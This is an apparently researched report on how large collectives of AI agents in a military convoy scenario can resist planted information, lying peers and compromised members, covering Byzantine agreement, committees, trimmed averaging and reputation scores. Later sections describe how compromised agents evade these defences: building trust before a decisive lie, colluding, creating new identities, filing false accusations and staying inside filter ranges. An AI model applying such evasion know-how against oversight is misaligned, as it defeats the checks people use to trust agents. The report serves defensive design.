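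Fewer links also slow down useful information, because the news about the cracked pier travels over the same connections as a false report of mines. With about ten messages per agent, the network would already be sparse. The theory of influence suggests paying more attention to how evenly the links are spread than to how many there are, since agents can have equal influence in a network with many links and a sparse network can still depend on one agent that everyone hears. Designers could calculate each agent's influence from a simulated network and remove some links to any agent that has too much.

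### Rewarding useful disagreement

Agents may also imitate one another because doing so increases their own reward. *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people estimated quantities and some of them could see others' answers. Seeing the answers made the crowd less accurate. The effect depended on the reward, and people paid for their own accuracy moved towards the group's average. Doing this is a sensible way to improve one's own estimate, but it deprives the group of independent estimates.

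*An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines* (Wang, Su and Plotkin, 2026) studies the same conflict in a mathematical model. Each member of a large group watches one of many factors and gives an opinion on a yes-or-no question. Members then copy the strategies of those who have earned more. If members earn more for being individually accurate, they all end up watching the single factor that predicts best, and the group loses the information that the other factors could have provided.

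A different reward, which Wang, Su and others proposed in 2025, keeps the variety. It is called feedback, and for each member it is

reward = own opinion × (truth − group's prediction).

Here the truth and the group's prediction are each +1 for yes or −1 for no, and an opinion is a number whose size shows how strongly the member holds it. Suppose the question is whether the north bridge is safe. The group says yes (+1) but the truth is no (−1), so the truth minus the prediction is −2. A member whose opinion was −0.5 gains 1, and one whose opinion was +1 loses 2. If the group is right, the difference is zero and nobody gains or loses. Members therefore gain by disagreeing only when the group is wrong.

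This reward pushes members towards whatever the group has neglected. If too many watch the weather, the group's remaining mistakes will come from neglecting road conditions, and a member that watches the roads will earn more. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, groups of about 10,000 members became almost perfectly accurate on problems with up to 100 factors, as long as each factor simply counted for or against an answer.

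The method fails when the meaning of one fact depends on another. Suppose a guard lights a lamp at exactly one end of a bridge when it is safe to cross, and at both ends or neither when it is dangerous. If all four combinations are equally common, an agent that sees only one end learns nothing about whether it is safe to cross, and a single vote among such agents can be right for at most three of the combinations. Wang and colleagues prove that a single vote cannot fully solve problems like this under any reward. In their simulations, groups that voted once and earned the feedback reward did no better than guessing.

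Their solution is to divide the members into groups that vote first, then combine the groups' verdicts in a second vote. They also change the reward, so that a member earns or loses only when its opinion could have changed its own group's verdict. With about 10,000 members in 101 groups, the simulated population reached 92 to 97 per cent accuracy on four test problems with two factors, but accuracy fell as the number of factors grew. A moderate number of groups worked best, because a single group is just a simple vote and very small groups contain too few different strategies to learn from.

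This model differs greatly from a collective of language models. The model's members don't exchange evidence, and they improve only over many rounds in which everyone eventually learns the truth. In war, a convoy crosses a bridge once, and nobody may ever find out whether the other bridge was mined. Developers could use this kind of reward to train agents in simulation, where the testers know the answers, but the agents might not behave the same way in a real war.

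Rewarding dissent also creates a problem for DARPA's plan to track members' reputations. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (2022), another theoretical study, finds that competitive rewards can make a group more accurate even though more of its members are wrong. If the group judges members by how often they are right, it will favour those that follow the majority and may cut off the few that could correct the group. It would be better to base an agent's reputation on how much worse the group's estimates become without that agent's reports.

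## Recognising planted and misleading information

Shared errors, lost facts and cascades can send the convoy to the wrong bridge without enemy interference. An enemy that knows about the two bridges can also try to influence the choice, and its false information can enter at three points.

The enemy may deceive the sensors, for instance by parking dummy tanks near the south bridge. In that case the drone's camera works properly, the agent interprets the picture as well as anyone could, and its message describes the picture accurately. The signs of deception are in the field, because a dummy tank, unlike a real one, doesn't weigh 50 tonnes, leave deep tracks or need fuel.

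False text may also get into the documents an agent searches or the notes it keeps as memory. If an agent finds a forged notice that the south bridge is mined, for example, the collective can check where the notice came from, when it appeared and whether any independent source supports it. If the agent copies the claim into its memory without the source, the collective can no longer trace the claim, which later looks like the agent's background knowledge.

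Finally, a loyal agent that has read the forged notice may warn its peers in good faith, and they are more likely to believe the warning if the agent has a good record. They can discover the mistake only by tracing the warning back to the notice, or by asking why agents with other sources disagree.

### Fifty reports of the same tanks

Errors can be correlated by accident, but a deceiver can also cause this deliberately by finding one trick that fools many sensors at once. Agreement between reports is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems.

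Suppose the collective thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that there are tanks near the south bridge. If there are tanks, the drones' cameras report them 90 per cent of the time, and in the other 10 per cent bad weather hides them from every camera. If there are none, there is a 30 per cent chance that the enemy has put out decoys that fool every camera. A report of tanks is therefore three times as likely if the tanks are real (0.9 / 0.3), so it raises the odds of tanks from even to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent. Fifty matching reports also give 75 per cent, because decoys that fool one camera fool the other 49 too.

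Adding a second type of sensor helps far more than adding another fifty cameras. If a radar has the same rates as the cameras and fails independently of them, matching reports from both are nine times as likely when the tanks are real as when they are not (0.81 / 0.09). That raises the probability that the tanks are real to 90 per cent.

Independence is hard to guarantee against an enemy that knows about both sensors and can build a decoy for both. If the chance that decoys fool the cameras and the radar together is 20 per cent instead of 9, two matching reports justify only 80 per cent confidence that the target is real. The 30 per cent figure could also rise, because an enemy that learns the collective acts on camera reports has reason to use decoys more often. If it uses them 60 per cent of the time, the fifty reports justify only 60 per cent confidence.

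Perfect agreement can even be a warning sign. Suppose that trees rather than weather hide real tanks, so that each camera independently has a 90 per cent chance of seeing them. On average, 45 of the 50 cameras would then report real tanks, and all 50 would do so about 0.5 per cent of the time. Decoys placed in the open would still fool all 50 cameras 30 per cent of the time. Fifty reports out of fifty would therefore be nearly 60 times as likely with decoys as with real tanks.

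### Judging the source and the report separately

Intelligence staffs in NATO countries give a report two grades, one for the reliability of its source and one for the credibility of its content. A trustworthy source can pass on something false, and an enemy agent can pass on something true. A collective could do the same in four steps:

1. Identify who made the original observation and whether they were in a position to know.
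2. Estimate from past reports how often this source is wrong, and how likely it is that the enemy controls it.
3. Compare the content with other evidence, leaving aside who supplied it.
4. Combine the two judgements into one probability.

Suppose a local informant reports mines at the south bridge, where the collective had put the chance of mines at 50 per cent. An honest informant would report mines 90 per cent of the time if they were there and 10 per cent of the time if they weren't. An informant under enemy control would report them either way. If the collective is certain that the informant is honest, the probability of mines rises to 90 per cent. It rises to 83 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance of enemy control, and to 63 per cent if there is a 50 per cent chance. Even if an honest informant never made mistakes, a 10 per cent chance of enemy control would limit the probability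 to 91 per cent. More messages from the same informant would not raise that limit.

To build a record of a source's reliability, the collective must find out whether many of that source's reports were true, and such confirmation may be rare in war. New sources start without a record, so the collective will discount some of their true reports. An enemy can also supply accurate but unimportant reports for months, then use the resulting trust to get one false report believed.

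Language models have trouble separating the two judgements. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 open-weight models on messages from Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the few players who are secretly wolves. The researchers took 1,224 messages from 200 games played by AI agents. In each message, one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright. Each model took the place of a villager. It rated the accuser and the target from −3 (a villager) to +3 (a wolf) before seeing the message, then reported how far its beliefs had shifted.

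When models trusted the accuser, their suspicion of the target rose by 0.94 points if the accuser was a villager and by 0.96 if it was a wolf. This is partly unavoidable, since a model that mistakes a wolf for a villager has little reason to discount its accusations. But an outright accusation also made the accuser look more honest, by about half a point for villagers and a third of a point for wolves. An enemy could therefore gain some trust just by accusing someone else.

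Larger models were better at discounting attacks by players they distrusted, but they also gave less weight to true warnings from those players. When a wolf they already distrusted attacked another player, models with at least 30 billion parameters became slightly less suspicious of the target (by 0.12 points), whereas the smallest models became more suspicious (by 0.30). A villager whom the larger models wrongly distrusted raised their suspicion of the target by only 0.10 points, compared with 0.37 for the smallest models. Yang and colleagues tested no model above 120 billion parameters and no closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which may behave differently.

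### Listing deception among the explanations

Intelligence analysts also use analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, asks how well each accounts for each piece of evidence, and looks above all for evidence that counts against an explanation. If deception is on the list, the analyst has to ask what the enemy would want the collective to see.

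The table applies this to the tanks near the south bridge. Decoys start at 15 per cent because they are present 30 per cent of the time when there are no tanks. The figures for tank tracks are invented for the example.

| | Real tanks | Decoys | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| Chance that the cameras report tanks | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Probability after the camera reports | 75% | 25% | 0% |
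| Chance of finding no tank tracks | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Probability after finding no tracks | 25% | 75% | 0% |

The missing tracks reverse the conclusion only because decoys were among the explanations considered. An agent that had considered only real tanks or an empty field would still believe the tanks were real, since an empty field could not explain the pictures.

The method takes time because somebody has to judge every piece of evidence under every explanation, so five explanations and 200 reports require 1,000 judgements. It also makes the collective slower to believe the truth. When the tanks are real, the cameras alone can never raise the probability that they are real above 75 per cent, so a planner who waits for 90 per cent would ignore a true report. Suspicion can also become impossible to refute if an agent takes missing tracks as a sign of decoys and visible tracks as a sign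 that the enemy faked the tracks too. To prevent this, the agent should write down what it would expect to find under each explanation before it looks.

In *AVCORP*, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to reason this way about the game Avalon. Two of the five players are secretly evil. In each round a team of two or three goes on a quest, which an evil member can sabotage anonymously, and then all the players discuss what happened. The model plays an investigator on the good side. For each other player it writes two explanations, one assuming the player is good and one assuming they are evil, both based on specific events and statements. It then rates its suspicion of each player. For those it strongly suspects, it also works out what they want the investigator to believe.

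After training, the best version of the small model named exactly the two evil players in 18 of 25 test games. Claude Opus 5.5 also managed 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. Guessing would succeed in about four. With so few games, the differences between the models are too small to rank them. The small model solved 12 games before training, but it was already writing out rival explanations then, so its improvement doesn't show how much the explanations help.

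Other language models wrote all the dialogue in these games, following tactics assigned by a program or another model. In 20 games played by people, the same trained version named both evil players in only seven. The untrained model did so in four or eight, depending on its instructions.

### Looking for evidence that is hard to fake

Once a collective has its list of explanations, it can look for an observation that would distinguish between them and that the deceiver could not easily fake. An agent first works out what would be different if the tanks were real, and how hard each difference would be for the enemy to imitate. Text and pictures are easy to forge, but the ground damage, fuel deliveries and radio traffic of a real tank unit are harder to imitate all at once. The agent then compares the most useful checks by how long they take and what they put at risk.

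Such a check can take time the convoy doesn't have. Sending a drone back for 40 minutes is reasonable if dawn is three hours away, but not if it is one hour away. The flight may also reveal which bridge the convoy is considering. In the example, real tanks leave no visible tracks 10 per cent of the time, so an agent that dismissed every report without tracks would miss one real group in ten.

In Avalon, if the investigator goes on a quest with one other player and the quest fails, that player must be evil, whatever anyone says. Saad and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write example analyses of 250 games for use in training. These identified both evil players in 84 of the 85 games with such a quest and in 149 of the other 165 (90 per cent). Both rates are probably too high, because the model that chose between two drafts of each analysis could see the players' true roles, but the comparison shows how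 much one certain fact can help.

AI agents often fail to look for such evidence even when it is easy to find. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) created four artificial collections of websites with 15,476 articles about invented people and events, so that agents could not rely on what their models had learned in training. The agents answered each of 587 questions ten times and could search and read almost without limit. In a second set of runs, the researchers put one plausible but false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent.

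Several independent articles supported each true answer, while each false claim typically appeared in only one. A little more reading could have exposed the false claims, but the agents rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and they remained highly confident in their wrong answers. The test covered six OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-5, so current models may do better.

An accurate document can still mislead an agent if it answers a slightly different question. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lazy Grounding*, gave search agents documents of this kind. The agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average over 12 combinations of model and test, and by 17.3 points in the worst case. In the convoy's case, an enemy could draw attention to a genuine engineers' report that clears another bridge on the same river for 60 tonnes. Every fact in the report would pass a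 check, so an agent also has to confirm which bridge and which date it refers to.

### When an honest agent passes it on

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups in which no agent intends to deceive. Groups of three agents answered questions about common sense, facts and morality. Some of the agents first read a passage supporting a wrong answer, without being told it might be false. The researchers compared the groups' debates with a majority vote among three agents that did not communicate, where the same number had read the passage. The study used three open-weight models.

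Whether debate did better than a vote depended on how many agents had false information. With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never clearly better. On the moral questions it was 7 to 12 points worse with all three models, because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded peers that would have outvoted it. With two or three misinformed agents, debate was up to 24 points better than a vote, although one of the three models benefited much less than the others. When all three agents had read the false passage, they still scored 16 to 45 points lower after debate than a single agent that had not read it. In the field, the number of misinformed agents would be unknown.

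The false answer spread because the misinformed agent disagreed with its peers more often and so had more chances to persuade them. Per disagreement, uninformed agents switched to its answer no more often than to any other peer's. The false answer also spread more easily when the misinformed agent spoke last. Accurate information spread at least as well. On the common-sense questions, giving one agent a true passage produced 48 to 81 per cent of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving one agent a false passage did only 25 to 28 per cent of the damage of giving it to all three.

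A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents were misinformed and then voted. The warning made no clear difference when the information was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never improved accuracy, and with two of the models it made moral judgements 7 or 8 points worse. Becker and colleagues note that this agent spoke after the others had already stated their answers. They used a false passage only if two other models had confirmed it to be misleading, so ordinary false reports would probably do less harm.

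### Lying players

Games such as Avalon and Werewolf also allow researchers to measure how well AI agents recognise deliberate liars. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used Mafia, a game similar to Werewolf, in which two players secretly work together. GPT-4 Turbo read transcripts of 35 games played by GPT-4o agents and 28 played by people, and named the two players in each game it considered most likely to be the mafia. The table compares GPT-4 Turbo's results with those of the trained Avalon detector.

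| Game | Both liars named | By guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Avalon, dialogue by AI | 72% | 17% |
| Avalon, human players | 35% | 10% |
| Mafia, AI players | 8% | 2% |
| Mafia, human players | 13% | 3% |

The Mafia figures are averages over transcripts that stop after different numbers of days. In the games between AI players, the detector named at least one liar 31 per cent of the time after one day of discussion, worse than the 38 per cent expected from guessing, and 69 per cent of the time after three days. Discussion probably helped, but part of the gain requires no skill at recognising lies, because the mafia kill an innocent player every night and the detector can therefore rule out more players in later transcripts.

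False alarms are a serious problem. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), agents played 100 games of Werewolf and judged whether each statement by another player was deceptive. By the paper's counts, they flagged 57 per cent of the deceptive statements, but also 44 per cent of the honest ones. Their flags were right 77 per cent of the time, which is hardly better than flagging at random, since 72 per cent of the statements were deceptive. These figures are only a rough guide, because the speakers themselves decided which of their statements were deceptive, and the paper's summary gives somewhat lower rates than its counts do.

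Players who kept secrets for good reasons also looked guilty. The doctor, who is on the villagers' side and protects one player each night, attracted more suspicion on average than the werewolves (61 per cent compared with 53). A military agent that is not allowed to reveal its sources could face the same problem.

These results apply only partly to military reporting. Players know that there are liars among them and usually how many, whereas a collective may contain none or several hundred. In war, unlike in the games, a false report will often come from a loyal agent that doesn't know it is false, and even a perfect lie detector would clear that agent. Players can also rarely check a claim outside the conversation, while a collective can send a drone to look. But an enemy has months to prepare a deception and can test it against the same models that the collective uses. The detection rates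 are therefore a poor guide to performance in the field. The false alarms are more likely to carry over, because honest agents in a collective will also hedge, omit things and change their minds.

### Withholding judgement

An agent that cannot tell whether a report is true can refuse to believe it, pass it on or act on it. Refusing to pass it on keeps a forgery from spreading, and waiting to act makes sense if better evidence will arrive before the decision is due. But if a convoy has to cross before dawn, waiting until noon means missing the crossing, which may be the worst option.

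Withholding suspect reports also removes true ones, and if forgeries are rare, most of the reports removed may be true. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 reports are false, and that a filter withholds 80 per cent of the false ones and 10 per cent of the true ones. It withholds 40 false reports and 95 true ones, so about 70 per cent of the withheld reports are true. At the rates from the Werewolf games, it would withhold about 28 false reports and 418 true ones.

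The loss is greater when a decision depends on several private facts. If the filter holds back each true report 10 per cent of the time, the bridge's weight limit and the tankers' weights both get through 81 per cent of the time. At the Werewolf rate, they would both get through only 31 per cent of the time.

An enemy can exploit this caution. Enough doubtful reports about both bridges can keep the convoy waiting until daylight, even if they don't convince the collective that the south bridge is mined. Before a mission, the collective should therefore decide how long it may wait and what it will do if the doubt remains.

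DICE gives withholding an important role. In the part of the programme on controlling single agents, DARPA restricts attacks to manipulation of the context an agent's model receives, including false documents, deceptive messages from peers and misleading observations. Agents must keep to their roles under attack for 1,000 reasoning steps in the second phase and 10,000 in the third. DARPA considers it "sufficient" for an agent to detect the manipulation and abstain from exchanges that would draw it away from its role. Stronger proposals can keep agents in their roles without abstaining, and can also consider attacks on the control software itself. In its answers to bidders, DARPA leaves it to them to describe the attacks their methods are meant to withstand.

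This requirement concerns an agent's conduct more than the truth of its beliefs. A route-planning agent that believes a forged notice about mines and recommends the north bridge has still kept to its role. The false belief is a problem for the programme's separate research on combining conflicting and deceptive reports. An agent could also meet the requirement by abstaining whenever it has any doubt, but a collective of such agents would probably fail its missions. The tests should therefore count both the true reports that agents refuse and the false ones they catch.

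## Finding and isolating compromised agents

Checking a report's content and origin can expose a forgery that a loyal agent has passed on by mistake. A compromised agent is a harder problem because it can choose what to say and tell different peers different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a member may behave in any way.

In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around an enemy city. They can communicate only by messenger, some of them may be traitors, and the loyal ones have to agree on a plan. The paper breaks this down into a simpler problem, in which one commander sends an order to several lieutenants. A solution has to meet two conditions:

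- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, they obey the order he sent.

In a collective, the commander is any agent that makes a report, and the lieutenants are the agents that receive it.

### Three agents are too few

Suppose the engineers' agent reports to two planners, A and B, who then compare what they heard. A heard that the pier is cracked, but B says it heard that the bridge is sound. There are two possible explanations:

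- The engineers' agent is honest and told both planners about the crack, and B is lying.
- The engineers' agent is compromised and told the planners different things, and B is honest.

A receives the same messages whether the engineers' agent or B is lying. If the engineers' agent is honest, A has to believe its report of a crack. Since A cannot tell the two cases apart, it also has to believe the report when the engineers' agent is lying. By the same reasoning, an honest B has to believe that the bridge is sound. So if the engineers' agent is lying, the two honest planners disagree, and more messages cannot resolve the disagreement.

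Adding a third planner solves the problem. Each planner tells the other two what it heard, then adopts the most common of the three versions it now has. If one planner lies, each honest planner still has two true versions and one false one. If the engineers' agent lies, all three planners are honest, so they compare the same three versions and reach the same conclusion.

In general, a group needs at least 3*f* + 1 members to tolerate *f* traitors. Lamport and colleagues prove this by reducing larger groups to the group of three. If a method could protect six agents against two traitors, three agents could use it by each playing two of the six parts. A single traitor among the three would control only two parts, so the method would protect the other two agents, but no method can protect a group of three against a traitor. The same limit applies even if the generals only need to attack within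 ten minutes of one another. A group of 100,000 agents can therefore tolerate at most 33,333 traitors.

The paper's method needs many more messages as the number of possible traitors grows, because agents also have to relay what others relayed to them. One report takes 9 messages among four agents with one possible traitor, 156 among seven with two, and 3,609 among ten with three. Later methods need far fewer.

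The limit falls much further when some agents can't message each other directly. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026), guaranteed agreement also requires that *f*, the number of compromised agents, be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of agents whose removal would split the network. If each agent exchanges messages with only ten others, removing those ten cuts it off, so the connectivity is at most 10. A collective of 100,000 agents could then be sure of reaching agreement with no more than four compromised agents, if the enemy could put them in the worst possible places.

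### What signatures change

These limits apply to messages that a relaying agent can alter. If every agent signs its messages with a digital signature that nobody else can forge, three agents are enough. B can no longer invent a message from the engineers' agent. If that agent signed two different reports, the planners can exchange them, and both will have proof that the reports conflict. They can then follow a rule they chose beforehand, such as treating the bridge as unsafe.

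If agents sign their messages, the honest ones can agree on what a peer reported no matter how many others are compromised, as long as the honest agents can reach one another through honest intermediaries. But each compromised agent's report still counts when the group combines many reports into one decision. An enemy that steals an agent's signing key can also send messages with valid signatures.

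Both versions assume that every message arrives and that agents notice when one is missing. A jammed radio link looks the same to the planners as an agent that refuses to answer, so a collective has to count broken links as failures too. This reduces the number of compromised agents it can tolerate.

### Agreeing on something false

A compromised agent can mislead every planner without contradicting itself. If the engineers' agent tells them all that an unsound north bridge is sound, they will all have the same wrong report. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution can only ensure that every processor uses the same ones. For example, they recommend that a missile defence system have several radars as well as several computers.

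An agreement method is therefore most useful for matters the group decides for itself, such as which agent has a task, when the convoy leaves or whether to expel a member. It cannot establish facts about the outside world, such as how much weight a bridge can carry.

### Committees and samples

If all 100,000 agents voted by messaging one another, they would send about 10 billion messages. DARPA plans for only 1 million in a whole mission, so a collective of this size has to delegate decisions to a smaller group.

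One way is to draw a committee at random. A committee of 31 can tolerate ten compromised members, and a round in which every member messages every other takes 930 messages. If 10 per cent of the collective is compromised, the chance of drawing more compromised members than the committee can tolerate is about 1 in 8,000. At 20 per cent, it rises to about 1 in 30. A committee of 100 would lower that to about 1 in 1,400, but each round would take 9,900 messages.

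Announcing the result takes more messages than reaching it. If all 31 members wrote to all 100,000 agents, they would send 3.1 million messages. With signatures, each agent needs only one message containing the result and the signatures of at least 11 members, at least one of whom must be honest. That takes about 100,000 messages, a tenth of the mission's total.

Committees have other weaknesses. The enemy must not be able to influence the draw, which is difficult to ensure without a central authority, or have time to attack the members after identifying them. More importantly, the members hold very little of the collective's information. If only one agent has a particular fact, that agent has about a 1 in 3,200 chance of sitting on a committee of 31. Committees are therefore better suited to settling disputes and judging accusations than to gathering evidence.

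An agent could put a question to ten random peers instead of convening a committee. Asking them takes 20 messages, including the replies. If 10 per cent of the collective is compromised, at least half of the sample will be compromised about 0.2 per cent of the time. Sampling works well for something most agents can observe, such as whether a radio channel is jammed. But if only 50 of the 100,000 agents have seen soldiers laying mines, a sample of ten will include at least one of them about 0.5 per cent of the time.

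### Averaging without the extremes

A simpler defence works for numbers, such as a weight limit or a position. Each agent discards the *f* highest and *f* lowest figures it receives from its neighbours and averages the rest. Repeating this over several rounds brings the honest agents' estimates together.

Suppose seven agents estimate the north bridge's weight limit. Five honest agents report 19, 20, 20, 21 and 22 tonnes, and two compromised ones report 60. The ordinary average is 31.7 tonnes, high enough to clear the 30-tonne tankers to cross. Discarding the two highest and two lowest figures leaves 20, 21 and 22, which average 21. As long as no more than two figures are false, the result always stays within the range of the honest ones, though a compromised agent can still pull it towards one end of that range.

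The method can also divide honest agents. If they form two camps with few links between them, each camp may discard the other's figures as extremes, and the two will never converge. The network therefore needs enough links between groups to prevent this, which engineers measure with a property called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of its agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group.

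An agent with ten neighbours can discard at most the four highest and four lowest figures and still have some left. If 1 per cent of the collective is compromised at random, any agent is very unlikely to have more than four compromised neighbours. At 10 per cent, about 150 of the 90,000 honest agents would have more than four. An enemy that can choose which agents to attack could far more easily compromise that many neighbours of a particular planner.

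### Tests on language models

Language models mostly exchange answers in words, which cannot be sorted from lowest to highest. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted the method to this case. Each agent's model scores its own answer and its neighbours' answers for correctness, from 0 to 1. The agent then discards up to *F* of the neighbours' answers that score lower than its own, starting with the lowest, and uses the rest to revise its answer. *F* is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that the method allows for. The network must be (*F* + 1)-robust, so that honest agents remain connected after discarding answers.

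They compared this with an earlier method that gives more weight to answers whose senders claim to be confident. Most tests had seven agents. Four ran on a strong model, two ran on a weaker one, and the seventh was compromised. It sent answers from a weak model and always claimed complete confidence. The table shows the accuracy of the four strong agents before the discussion and after six rounds in which every agent could communicate with every other.

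| Test | Compromised agents | Weighting by claimed confidence | Scoring by the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (100 problems) | 1 of 7 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 1 of 7 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| Five common-sense tests | 1 of 7 | 53% → 38% | 53% → 56% |
| AIME 2025 (hard mathematics) | 1 of 7 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 (hard mathematics) | 3 of 7 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

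Claimed confidence is a poor basis for trust, since a lying agent can claim as much as it likes. When the receiving agents did the scoring, they prevented nearly all of the damage, even in the last test, where more than a third of the agents were compromised and the four honest ones ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. This is consistent with the one-third limit, which applies to guaranteed agreement on what somebody reported. A strong model can recognise a wrong answer to a mathematics problem by working through the problem itself.

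However, the strong agents gained little from the discussion. Their scores changed by only a few points, and on the two hardest tests they would have done better to ignore their peers. The weaker agents benefited more, and their accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 55 per cent.

The tests also used only seven or nine agents and one fairly crude kind of attack. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may give correct answers low scores and so fail to correct its own mistake. This weakness would matter more in the convoy's case, because reasoning alone cannot show whether a bridge is mined. An agent that believed the bridge was clear would probably give a true warning a low score.

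The method also requires many model calls and messages. Each agent makes 13 model calls over six rounds, so a collective of 100,000 would make 1.3 million. If each agent sent its answer to ten neighbours in every round, the collective would send 6 million messages to settle one question.

Anand and Pappas tested the original numerical method on language models. Fifteen honest agents running on the small model Llama 3.2 3B had to agree on any whole number from 0 to 50, while compromised agents pushed for very high or very low numbers. With four compromised agents, the honest agents all agreed in between none and half of the runs, depending on how random the model's output was. When software removed the extreme numbers before the agents saw them, the honest agents all agreed in 90 to 100 per cent of runs. Each of these figures comes from only ten runs.

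Removing too many numbers did no harm in this test. The agents still always agreed when the software discarded the six highest and six lowest numbers, even with only four, two or no compromised agents. But any number was as good as any other, so discarding honest agents' numbers could not lose useful information. The compromised agents also didn't know about the filter, and the paper notes that an attacker could evade it by proposing numbers within the range of the honest agents' proposals.

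Delay may be a greater danger than a false result. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran a similar game in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, and only 41.6 per cent of 600 runs ended in valid agreement even when every agent was honest. The rate fell from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16. When they added one to four compromised agents to a group of eight honest ones, the group seldom settled on an invalid result but often ran out of time, which could be enough for an enemy trying to delay a convoy until daylight.

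Even when no agents were compromised, groups using the larger of the two models reached agreement less often if their instructions warned of possible traitors: 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent without the warning. The warned groups also took about twice as long. It would therefore be better to have software filter messages in the background than to tell every agent to distrust its peers.

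### How reputation scores work

All of these defences treat each question separately. A reputation score carries information over from one question to the next, so that a member that has often been wrong has less influence later. A simple version, called Beta reputation, counts an agent's good and bad reports:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2).

A new agent's score starts at 50 per cent and rises to 95 per cent after 18 good reports and no bad ones. Two other well-known systems are EigenTrust, which gives more weight to ratings from trusted members, and TrueSkill, which was developed for online games and estimates a player's skill from wins and losses.

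An agent's reputation score is only as reliable as the judgements of its past reports. *AgentReputation* (2026) proposes keeping separate scores for different kinds of task. This would help when an agent reads loading lists well but knows nothing about mines. The paper also proposes recording whether a quick automatic check or an expert review confirmed each result. If nobody can check the facts, a collective may count a report as good when it matches the group's final decision. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for knowledge bases that agents maintain together, uses this method. Its scores separate honest from malicious agents only if honest agents form an effective majority, and even then an honest agent loses reputation when it is right and the group is wrong.

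### How an enemy gets around them

A patient agent can build up a high score with good reports before it lies. After 98 good reports, an agent's Beta score is 99 per cent, and one disastrous lie lowers it only to 98 per cent. Counting recent reports more heavily makes the score fall faster after a lie, but it also lets the agent recover faster. According to *Deliberative Curation*, this weighting can also let malicious agents keep their scores up by being very active, and penalise honest agents that go quiet for a while. A drone should not lose credibility because it has had nothing to report for three weeks.

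Colluding agents can vote together or vouch for one another. For example, three agents that have each earned 2.5 times the normal weight can outvote seven ordinary ones by 7.5 to 7. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to prevent this. Before the system combines the agents' answers, a small model checks each answer and a separate program looks for suspicious behaviour, so a good record does not guarantee influence. The system also limits the combined weight of agents that run on the same model. It temporarily reduces the weight of agents that have recently behaved suspiciously, but they can later regain it.

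Zhang and colleagues tested the defence on mathematics problems with seven kinds of attack, including patient agents, groups that gave different arguments for the same wrong answer, and agents that changed a single arithmetic operation in an otherwise honest solution. Accuracy averaged 62 per cent across the attacks, compared with 54 per cent for the best alternative and 67 per cent without any attack, so the defence reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. The researchers assume that the system knows which model each agent uses and that every agent keeps one identity throughout.

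An enemy can attack the second assumption by creating new members. An agent with a ruined score can return under another name, and one attacker can add a thousand agents that all support its version of events. This problem is more pressing because DARPA expects agents to create other agents in the third phase of its programme. Giving newcomers little weight would help, but it would also discount honest replacements for agents lost in battle. Alternatively, each new agent could share its creator's weight, so that an agent gains no influence by creating others.

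Bad agents can exploit the procedure for reporting bad behaviour. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated groups in which half the agents were bad and any agent could report another for breaking the rules. In the simplest version, a single report was enough to remove an agent. In two of the three settings, a marketing platform and a contest between chatbots, good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones because the bad agents filed false reports against their rivals.

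Some of those bad agents made false accusations without being instructed to, after the researchers had trained them on unrelated bad material, such as harmful medical advice and insecure computer code. In the third setting, a shared fishery, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, apparently because they too would benefit from stopping others from overfishing. The best procedure judged each agent's record over time and penalised repeated false reports more and more heavily. When both removed the same share of bad agents, it removed half as many good ones as the simplest version.

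### Expelling 4,950 honest agents

Even an accurate detector will flag many honest agents if compromised ones are rare. If 1 per cent of 100,000 agents are compromised, a detector that catches 95 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones will flag 950 compromised agents and 4,950 honest ones.

| | Compromised | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| In the collective at the start | 1,000 | 99,000 |
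| Expelled | 950 | 4,950 |
| Remaining | 50 | 94,050 |

Only 16 per cent of the expelled agents were compromised. The purge reduces the compromised share of the collective from 1 per cent to about 0.05 per cent, but it also expels one honest agent in twenty, and the collective loses whatever only those agents knew. The chance that the convoy loses the agent with the weight limit, the agent with the loading list or both is almost 10 per cent. If the collective ran the detector ten times and the false alarms were independent, only 60 per cent of the honest agents would remain.

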